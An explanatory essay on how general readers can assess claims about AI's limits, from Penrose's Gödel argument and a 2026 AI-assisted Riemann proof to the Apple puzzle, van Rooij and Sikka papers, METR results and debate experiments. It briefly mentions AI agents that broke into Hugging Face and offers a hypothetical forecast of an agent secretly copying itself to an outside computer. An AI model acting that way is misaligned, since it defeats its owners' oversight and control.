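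Newspaper reviews of the second book could give readers very different impressions. The *Los Angeles Times*' "Question of Consciousness Unanswered in Elegant Effort" called the book elegant though difficult and said that Penrose was "no kook", so critics could not simply dismiss his views. It mentioned Gödel's theorem without examining the argument, and concluded that Penrose and his critics would never persuade each other. Putnam, writing for *The New York Times*, called the book's appearance a "sad episode in our current intellectual life". He said that all experts in mathematical logic had long rejected the argument, and that it was a mathematical fallacy, not a philosophical disagreement. He also used the telephone-book program to explain in plain English where the argument went wrong.

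Penrose's conclusion could also spread without his argument. In 1994, C@LLING JAPAN's *The Emperor's New Mind*, a review for language teachers, stated that computers cannot emulate human thought, partly because the brain can rewire itself. But artificial neural networks also change their own connections during training. A blogger who finished the book at 81 wrote, in a post called *The Emperor's New Mind*, that the detailed mathematics was "beyond me" and that he had skipped it, but he felt the book had added tremendously to his knowledge. It may well have, since much of it explains established physics. Even Doyle, who rejected the argument, thought the book worth reading for the physics alone. But readers who learn a lot from the physics may come to trust Penrose on the logic too.

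Readers also had good reasons to respect Penrose. He shared the Wolf Prize in physics with Stephen Hawking in 1988 and won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for his work on black holes. Oxford University Press's *The Emperor's New Mind* still quotes a *New York Times* reviewer who wrote that when Penrose talks, "scientists listen". Another online review, titled *The Emperor's New Mind*, cites his authority as one of the greatest living mathematicians.

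Penrose's credentials were more misleading than a film star's would have been, because they seemed relevant. He was a professor of mathematics, and Gödel's theorem is a mathematical result. But he worked in geometry and physics, and few outsiders know that a great mathematician may have little training in logic. Feferman, who was trained in logic, worried that Penrose's scholarship was stretched thin so far from his own field.

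### Which steps a general reader can test

The disputed step in Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem does not require complex numbers or any other advanced mathematics. McCarthy thought that a person who has to be told about complex numbers would miss much that is essential in *The Emperor's New Mind*, and this is probably true of the chapters on quantum mechanics. Dennett says that in those chapters readers change from participants to spectators, because they do not know what would count as a good objection.

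| Part of the argument | What a careful lay reader can do | What takes training in logic |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | Notice whether a summary keeps the condition that F is consistent | Check the full proof |
| "We see that G(F) is true" | Ask how anyone knows that F is consistent | Confirm that F can prove the "if" statement |
| "So no program can match us" | Think of programs nobody understands, and of mathematicians who were wrong | Confirm that a formal system matches every theorem-printing program |
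| Repeating the step forever | Very little | Judge which stages a program can label |
| The second argument | See that it requires certainty about one's own soundness | Judge whether the limit to P-sentences avoids the paradox |

Lay readers have an advantage in judging Penrose's argument because he claims to prove that something is impossible, and a single gap is enough to spoil a proof. A reader who asks how we know that F is consistent, and finds no good answer, has a reason not to accept the conclusion, even if every other step is too hard to follow. The conclusion could still be true, and a person who rejects the argument might believe for other reasons that the mind is not a computer.

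Readers will find it harder to tell whether someone has filled the gap. Penrose thought he had done so in *Shadows of the Mind*, where his answers take up much of a long book. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) calls this argument unique in philosophy for how far it goes into the technicalities of logic. He says this is not Penrose's fault, because what machines can do in principle is a technical question.

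At this point most readers have to rely on signs of trustworthiness such as those on Goldman's list, and Feferman's opinion is one of the most useful. He was a leading logician who found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, yet he said that the argument from Gödel's theorem did nothing to strengthen his view. Because he already shared Penrose's conclusion, a wish to avoid it cannot explain why he rejected the argument.

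Penrose's history also counts against explaining the dispute by motives alone. He says his view was probably close to strong AI until he learned about Gödel's theorem in a Cambridge course in 1952 or 1953, which changed his mind. He also says he was "enormously gratified" to learn that the theorem did not put any truths beyond human reason. He could have been both honestly persuaded and pleased with the result.

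### What the Riemann proof changes

Penrose's popular readers could easily come away with the simpler belief that computers cannot do deep mathematics. According to Time, his first major point was that the mind can reach insights "forever inaccessible to computers". *The Emperor's New Mind* shows that "human thinking can never be emulated by a machine", according to a publisher's description on Schweitzer Online.

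On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

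AI solved many problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, which would have been impossible if computers could not do deep mathematics. Giving Alpöge all the credit for the insight into the Riemann hypothesis would not explain the other results. In October alone, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-driven solutions to open questions. Doyle had pointed out the underlying mistake in 1990, when he wrote that computers' inability to determine *all* mathematical truths does not mean that they cannot determine *any*.

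The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not affect Penrose's claim about Gödel sentences. Lean has fixed axioms and rules, so Gödel's theorem applies to it, and if Lean is consistent it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Lean contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the hypothesis is not that sentence. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that researchers had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's library, so it was an ordinary mathematical statement that people had chosen in advance. No list of theorems proved by AI, however long, could refute Penrose's claim, because he says only that some truths will always be missing from it.

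Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a particular computation never stops. It is therefore equivalent to a P-sentence, the only kind of sentence that Penrose's second argument needs. Nobody could settle the hypothesis for 167 years, until a mathematician did so with the help of a computer program. The supposed human advantage over machines may still exist in principle, but it did not help people here.

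Anyone who accepts the Lean proof also has to trust that Lean's axioms and rules are sound, which Lean cannot prove about itself. Mathematicians trust them because they find the axioms plausible and have not run into a contradiction. This is strong evidence, but not the certainty that Penrose's argument requires. Mathematicians seem to work very well without that certainty, since this evidence was enough for them to accept the proof of the most famous problem in their field.

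Penrose also made predictions that do not depend on Gödel sentences, and these have held up less well. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy-flowing, intelligent-sounding conversation, which chatbots now do every day. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would eventually reveal a computer's lack of genuine understanding in most cases. This is harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as understanding.

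Since the Riemann proof, some critics have moved from what AI can prove to what it can explain. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this definition, the AI proofs are not proofs. The complaint has some basis. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. He first said such a paper would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and the real length was 60,000.

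Mathematicians have good reason to want proofs that teach them something, but redefining "proof" does not make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain. This proof also may not stay unreadable for long. Within five days there was a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The claim has also become much weaker than the one Penrose's readers took from his books. They thought a theorem had shown that machines would never equal the best human mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede accept that AI is settling famous problems, but object that people learn too little from the results.

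Neither claim gives much comfort to someone who fears an AI takeover, because taking over would not require a system to prove its own Gödel sentence or explain its reasoning. If that reasoning is too long for anyone to follow, people may even find it harder to notice that something has gone wrong.

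## Recent claims that AI has reached a limit

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers claimed to have found several limits on what AI can do. One claim was based on puzzles that a team at Apple gave to AI models, another on a proof about machine learning, and a third on a count of the operations inside a language model. Critics answered all three, and AI has since improved enough to test what many people took the claims to mean.

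### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They gave the models four puzzles that become harder as they get bigger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and each had 25 attempts at each size.

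One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was nearly perfect with five disks. At seven or eight disks the models began to fail, and with more they almost never succeeded. More surprisingly, the models wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of room for more. They also did no better when the researchers gave them a method and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

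The Guardian's headline was *Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems* (2025). The quoted words come from the paper, but "complex problems" covers far more than the four puzzles used in it. The newspaper also ran a column by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, headlined *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* (2025). The models, like a child, could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three or four disks. Few adults would write out the solution for eight disks without a mistake, and the Apple team did not test any people.

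Anyone can work out how long the solutions are. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which makes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Apple team allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimated that each move takes about 10.

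| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

With 15 disks, the list is about five times the allowance, so a model would fail however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues later removed every puzzle with more than 12 disks. But the list for eight disks uses only 4% of the allowance, so its length cannot explain why models were already failing at that size.

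### A reply with its own mistakes

Lawsen's best objection was about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple team had included such cases and counted them as failures. A reader doesn't need to know the mathematics to ask whether anyone has shown that each puzzle can be solved. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

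The reply had errors too. Claude Opus, an AI model, did most of the writing, and Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke. The first version assumed that a model had to write out its whole list again after every move, so it would run out of room at six or seven disks, the size at which the models failed. But commenters noticed that the models did not work this way. In the corrected version, a model runs out of room at 12 or 13 disks, so lack of room no longer explains the failures at six or seven.

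Lawsen kept the conclusion and argued that models cut long answers short by choice. In one user's test, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some of the failures, but a model that stops early gives an incomplete list of moves rather than a wrong one, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first mistake typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

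Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. The Apple team objected that the models had probably seen such programs in training. They likely had, but this also supports Lawsen's view that the models knew the method. The models could not carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves, and the two sides disagree about whether to call that a failure of reasoning.

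A sudden collapse can also result from a small, steady rate of error. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is

0.99^31 ≈ 73% with five disks, and

0.99^255 ≈ 8% with eight.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a mistake within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle but got through more than 100 moves on a 10-disk one. The Apple team also set one model, DeepSeek-R1, to always choose its most likely next token, which removed the effect of chance. It then failed completely at eight disks, where it had previously succeeded 18% of the time. So randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause of the failures, although a model can still make mistakes without it.

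Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the puzzle tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The same models solved River Crossing with over 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible cases. Puzzles that large need a bigger boat, and Shojaee and colleagues think this changes them too much for a good test of planning.

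Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that asked a language model for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. It solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The result shows that people can build a reliable system out of a model that makes mistakes, but not that a model could have organised the work by itself, because the researchers had divided up the task and supplied the method.

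### A proof about learning from human behaviour

An experiment on the models of early 2025 can't show what later models will do, but a proof might. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that building human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that large cases can't be solved in practice, even though they can be in principle.

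The thought experiment involves an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, even one not yet invented. The engineer has to find a program, within a given length limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. If a situation allows 100 possible responses and a person might give any of 10 of them, a program that picks at random will seem human 10% of the time. The engineer's program has to do only slightly better than that, and the engineer doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

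The proof that this is intractable goes roughly like this:

1. There is a known problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get examples from an unknown source, each with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. You have to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
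3. Suppose the engineer had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. You could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, then test the resulting program on new examples. If it beat chance, you would know that a perfect program exists.
4. You would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, which is impossible. So the engineer has no such method.

van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and will be a "decoy" at best. Radboud University, where van Rooij works, announced the paper as *Don't believe the hype: AGI is far from inevitable* (2024). This headline is more cautious than the paper, since something can be far from inevitable and still quite likely.

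Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the third step. The engineer's method has to learn from records of human behaviour, but the step uses it on examples that may have nothing to do with humans. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those examples, because human behaviour is full of patterns that a method could use. For example, people who play chess nearly always follow the rules.

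The step would be valid if the method had to learn from every possible source. But then the theorem proves only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't rule out a fast method that can learn from a particular source.

Guerzhoy also applied the argument to labelling photographs. The mathematics stays the same if we replace human behaviour with photograph labels, so the argument would also prove that computers can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, although they have done so since 2012. It would even prove that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

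Most readers couldn't find the gap in the formal proof, but they could try this substitution or ask where the proof uses a fact about people. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". Proofs of this kind often go through unrelated problems, so this isn't an error in itself, but the connection to humans then has to come from somewhere else, and in this proof it never does.

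Their reading of the evidence is also hard to test, because they can explain any AI success by saying the test was too easy. They expect AI to look human only in careless tests, and tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough".

### Counting a language model's operations

The third claim has a simpler argument. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from the fact that a language model does a fixed amount of computing on a prompt of a given length. If the prompt has N tokens, and the model represents each one by a list of d numbers, they estimate the amount at roughly N² × d operations. When they measured a small model on prompts of 17 tokens, it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

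They argue that the model cannot do a task that needs more operations than this, and will "unavoidably hallucinate". They count an answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task correctly, even if the answer happens to be right. They add that one AI agent cannot reliably check another's work, because checking may take as much computing as doing the task.

The paper got little attention until January 2026, when WIRED interviewed its co-author Vishal Sikka, a former technology chief at the software company SAP. "There is no way they can be reliable," he said of AI agents. The website Futurism then published Landymore's story *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The headline leaves out the paper's condition that models fail "beyond a certain complexity". Readers who reached the last paragraph would know the headline was wrong, because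 Sikka says there that the limit applies to a "pure" language model and that people can build components around the model to overcome it.

The argument also has a gap that readers can see without advanced mathematics. N² × d is roughly the amount of computation for one token, but a model can write many tokens. The small model used about 6 billion operations for each token of its prompt. If it wrote out 10,000 tokens of working, it would perform at least another 60 trillion operations. Ordinary computers also do calculations too long for one step by breaking them into many small ones.

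Sikka and Sikka reply that each step in a reasoning model is still limited, and that the allowance of tokens is far too small for many tasks. The first point matters only if the task can't be split into smaller steps, and most calculations can. The second is correct for some tasks. To find the shortest route through 20 cities by comparing every possible route, you would have to look at

19! / 2 ≈ 60,000,000,000,000,000 routes.

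Neither a model nor a person could write down all of these routes, and nobody needs to, because much better methods exist. Mathematicians have used them to prove which route through 85,900 points is shortest. The Sikkas do state that their figure assumes no shortcuts.

Another of their examples fails by their own formula. Multiplying two 100-by-100 tables of numbers takes a million multiplications by the school method. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million. The model therefore has more than enough operations before it writes a word. It may still get the answer wrong, because it may not use those operations to multiply the tables, but the operation count doesn't show that it must get the answer wrong.

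Outside tools weaken the argument further. A model that can run programs needs to write only a few lines of code for the Tower of Hanoi, which an ordinary computer then runs. Tools can also check a model's work. In November 2026, for example, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the Lean software rather than another language model. The Sikkas accept that combined systems, and groups of models working together, can do more than one model alone. This exception is large because the AI agents that companies sell are usually combined systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had tools and worked in the hundreds.

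A general reader can easily check the paper's references, which list Vishal Sikka's company, Vianai Systems, as a source of ways to make language models more rigorous. Sikka therefore has something to gain if people think that plain models are unreliable. The paper also cites the Apple experiment as support, so readers should not count the paper and the experiment as independent discoveries of the same limit.

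Mathematicians have argued, by reasoning related to Gödel's and Turing's, that hallucinations are inevitable. Even if the proof is sound, it may matter little in practice, because it doesn't establish whether errors will happen every day or once in a thousand years. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

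If the broad versions of these claims were right, AI should have stopped improving at long and difficult tasks. METR tests this by measuring time horizons. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long experts take to complete various tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, and find the task length at which the chance is 50%.

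Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that rapid progress made longer ones necessary. The time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 are therefore only roughly comparable, but a change in tasks could hardly explain all of such a large increase. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months by November.

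Progress in mathematics was just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, a month after the Apple paper, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the level saturated, meaning the best models now find it so easy that it can't be used to compare them.

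These results are hard to reconcile with the headline that agents cannot do functional work, or with the idea that AI breaks down whenever a problem becomes complex. They are less relevant to the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, which is about behaving like a human, because a system can solve problems that no human can solve and still be nothing like one. But van Rooij and colleagues also applied their conclusion to reasoning and problem-solving, and said that AI's errors there could not stay small. A score of 97.6% is hard to explain if that is true.

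Both tests favour the kind of work AI does best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that progress has sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on one test that models took without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

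A success rate of 50% is also far from reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a 27-hour time horizon is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of

27 × log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 8.7 hours,

and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times out of 100 could therefore agree with Vishal Sikka about reliability while rejecting his theorem.

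### What is left of the three claims

The Apple experiment still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, could not accurately follow a simple procedure for a few hundred steps, even when they were given the procedure and had plenty of room to write. This weakness was surprising in models that did well on mathematics exams. Researchers would need a new experiment to find out whether the models of late 2026 share it. Those models' success on long tasks doesn't settle the question, because on those tasks they can use tools and correct their mistakes.

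The proof by van Rooij and colleagues supports the claim that no fast method can learn every pattern, even among patterns that a short program could produce. Whether a fast method can learn human behaviour therefore depends on what that behaviour is like, and nobody has proved that it is easy enough to learn. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. People who say it must arrive because the brain is a kind of computer are also mistaken, since something can be possible in principle but never feasible.

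Sikka and Sikka are right that a language model does a limited amount of computing before each token. If it has to answer at once, with no working and no tools, it can answer some hard questions only by luck. This is a good reason to let a model work at length and to check its results with other software, but it doesn't show that the whole system has a low limit on what it can do.

### The "general AI agent" of 2025

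Popular accounts also exaggerated what AI could do. In March 2025 the Chinese app Manus went viral as a "general AI agent", which suggests it could do almost any task. Lazzaro (2025), in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*, reported that reliability problems had plagued Manus and called it only the latest agent to fall short. METR's figure for the best models' time horizon that month was only about an hour, so a reader who knew it would have had good reason to doubt that any app could do general office work unsupervised.

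Early in 2025, Marcus predicted in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* that the year's agents would be unreliable demonstrations. He was largely right about Manus. He also thought that agents probably wouldn't work well this decade "except in narrow use cases". That prediction is harder to judge because it depends on whether programming and mathematics count as narrow.

Journalists have also overstated METR's results. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* told readers that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. METR had measured the length of software tasks AI could complete, and doubling that length does not make AI twice as good overall. The doubling time turned out to be shorter than seven months, so the story exaggerated what was improving but not how fast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people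 share the graph online to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff, a much larger claim than the graph supports.

Businesses had not seen such a change by November 2026. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, cites a review by the research firm Gartner in which fewer than 10% of companies' agent projects were giving a "robust" return. Customers used agents to order 504 of the 320 million trips and deliveries that Uber handled in the week of Halloween. That is weak evidence of what agents can do, since people may prefer to place their own orders. Stronger evidence comes from Australia's Commonwealth Bank, which planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs as it introduced agents, then reversed the decision when calls from customers surged.

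## What helps general readers judge better

The headlines about Apple's puzzles left out which models had failed, what tools they lacked, and whether people would have done better. A reader with those facts could have judged the claim quite well without training in computer science. Journalists can supply these facts. Readers can also listen to both sides of a dispute, look for an easy independent check, or ask a chatbot.

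### Reporting that explains a dispute

Simple articles can make readers too sure of their own judgement. Lisa Scharrer's team thinks this happens because readers take jargon as a sign that a subject is complex, and an easy text lacks that sign. Fradera advises science writers to keep their articles accessible but state the caveats and limitations of new findings. A sentence such as "specialists dispute this step" might show the complexity without the jargon. That is a sensible guess, but the experiment Fradera describes did not test warnings.

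Journalists may find that sentence hard to write, because most of them are lay readers too. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a 2025 paper for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time says that journalists often cannot directly assess what experts tell them. Many people advise them to report the scientific consensus. Doing so would have kept industry-funded doubters out of many stories about tobacco and climate change, but it helps little when experts disagree as widely as they do about an AI takeover.

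Vanessa Schipani, a philosopher and former fact checker whom Time interviewed, thinks that experts earn trust by responding to evidence and to the public's values, and that journalists should therefore report how they respond. A journalist can ask experts why they prefer their explanation to its rivals, what evidence would change their minds, and whether anyone is looking for that evidence. If one AI expert names a test result that would change her mind and another says that nothing could, readers learn something useful about both, even if they can't follow either argument.

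Schipani also wants journalists to ask how much evidence an expert considers enough, since the answer depends partly on which mistake the expert fears more. Some scientists worry most about banning a useful pesticide that turns out to be fairly safe, while others worry most about allowing one that turns out to be toxic. Similarly, two AI researchers could both estimate a 5% chance of an AI takeover, but one might call the risk small and the other might call it an emergency. A story that quoted only those descriptions, without the estimate, would make the researchers seem to disagree about the facts.

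The evidence for this kind of reporting is mixed. Time describes a German study in which science communicators gained credibility, especially with politically sceptical people, by explaining their view and accepting that others might reasonably disagree. But other research cited by Schipani suggests that people trust science less when reports emphasise disagreement. These studies measured trust, but propagandists can also acknowledge opposing views, and more trust improves a reader's judgement only if the expert deserves it.

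### Public deliberation

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts. Then they repeat the survey. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll held over a weekend in October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The participants took a short quiz before and after, and the briefing materials contained all the answers.

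| Quiz question | Americans correct before | Americans correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Some challenges of using them | 51.2% | 63.4% |
| What it means when chatbots "hallucinate" | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| How chatbots work | 29.5% | 37.3% |
| What data language models train on | 19.5% | 24.4% |

People learned something, but after a weekend most of the Americans still could not identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work. They were also unusually willing to learn. Only 393 of the 4,082 Americans the polling firm interviewed completed the event. Chang and colleagues found that on questions with one right answer, gains came with fewer "don't know" answers, so participants may have been filling gaps more than correcting false beliefs.

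Deliberation also made people view AI more favourably. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten. Among 319 Americans who discussed AI glasses in November 2025, it rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. Meta, which sells AI glasses, organised that event with the lab, although an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials.

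At Harvard, by contrast, Kestin and Soares found that people thought AI was more dangerous after an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both changes could be reasonable, because a technology can be useful today and dangerous later. But an event can shift opinion in either direction, so a change of opinion doesn't show that people's judgement has improved.

The participants who discussed AI glasses became more cautious on some points. The share who opposed glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. In the same month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier ones with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action, according to the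 Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

These events were mostly about what people want from AI, and members of the public are the best authorities on that. Whether a superintelligence would escape human control is a question of fact, and a group can still get it wrong after a weekend of discussion. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Its members would have to assess the danger as well as say what they want, and the quiz results suggest they would need much more than a weekend to do so.

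### Judging a debate

Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure whether a debate improves judgement. Much of this work comes from AI safety, where researchers hope that people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by having two systems argue in front of a human judge.

In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), two language models debated questions about a story that the human judges had not read. Judges who read the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had only the question. But the debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, which is help that readers of popular accounts rarely have.

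Later results have been less impressive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and report that debate does not consistently help when the debaters have no hidden text to quote from. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges who read debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time.

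Carro and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a lay reader's situation. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of the same AI model, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general subject.

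The share of participants who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

The debate group's final score is not much better than tossing a coin. The percentages imply that about 92 people read the debates and 80 had the single adviser, so the final gap between the groups is

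8.9 points ± 1.96 × √(0.576 × 0.424 / 92 + 0.488 × 0.512 / 80) ≈ 9 ± 15 points.

The debate group improved, but the experiment was too small to show that the group ended up more accurate than the other one. The debaters were also equally skilled and one of them was always right, whereas on a television panel one guest may be a much better speaker and both may be wrong.

Across the groups that read debates, 61.3% of answers were right, but this rose to 74.0% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Confidence seems to be a better sign of accuracy when people have heard both sides, although about a quarter of the confident people were still wrong. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When the researchers instead combined people's separate answers in a vote that gave confident people more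 weight, the groups were right 65.3% of the time.

A reader with time for two articles should probably read one and then a critic's reply to it, and make up their mind before asking what their friends think.

### Checks that cost little

Readers can check some claims with simple subtraction. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report, positive views of AI among its American participants fell by 9.7 points between the 2023 and 2025 events, but the figures it gives, 54.4% and 47.2%, are 7.2 points apart.

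Dated forecasts take a little more arithmetic. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of AI's Olympiad success by 2025 at 8.6% and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI succeeded, so their scores on this question were

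(1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 for the specialists, and

(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters.

Both forecasters did much worse than a person who knew nothing and said 50%. One question is a poor test, though, and averages over dozens of questions that all the forecasters answered are a better comparison. Few experts in popular accounts have a forecasting record that allows this. Jon Kåre Time mentions the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between experts who know many small things and experts who apply one big idea to everything. The second kind make predictions that are compelling, which suits a popular book, but less accurate.

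Readers can ask people who predict an AI takeover what they expect to see first, because it would be too late to check a forecast of extinction after the event. "By the end of 2028, an AI agent will copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there for a month without its owner's knowledge" is a forecast that could fail. If several such forecasts failed, readers would have a reason to trust the forecaster's prediction of a takeover less. For the same reason, sceptics should name things they expect AI not to do by a certain date.

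Public benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores, are most helpful for judging claims about what AI cannot do. A reader can often find out in a few minutes whether current models still fail at something they failed at a year ago. In 14 months, AI went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them, so a year-old failure may be out of date. High scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions in training, companies choose which results to advertise, and a test with "reasoning" in its name may measure only one kind of puzzle.

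Computer proof-checking is the strongest of these checks. Lean's core is a fairly small program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules, regardless of whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. Readers can therefore trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without following any of its millions of lines. They still have to rely on other people to run the check and to confirm that the formal statement matches the headline, because Lean would also accept a proof of a much weaker theorem with the same name.

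Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, does not check what a theorem implies about AI. A computer had checked a version of Gödel's theorem before Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind*. That did not help settle the dispute about his argument, because the disputed step is a claim about people, namely that mathematicians can see that their own methods are consistent.

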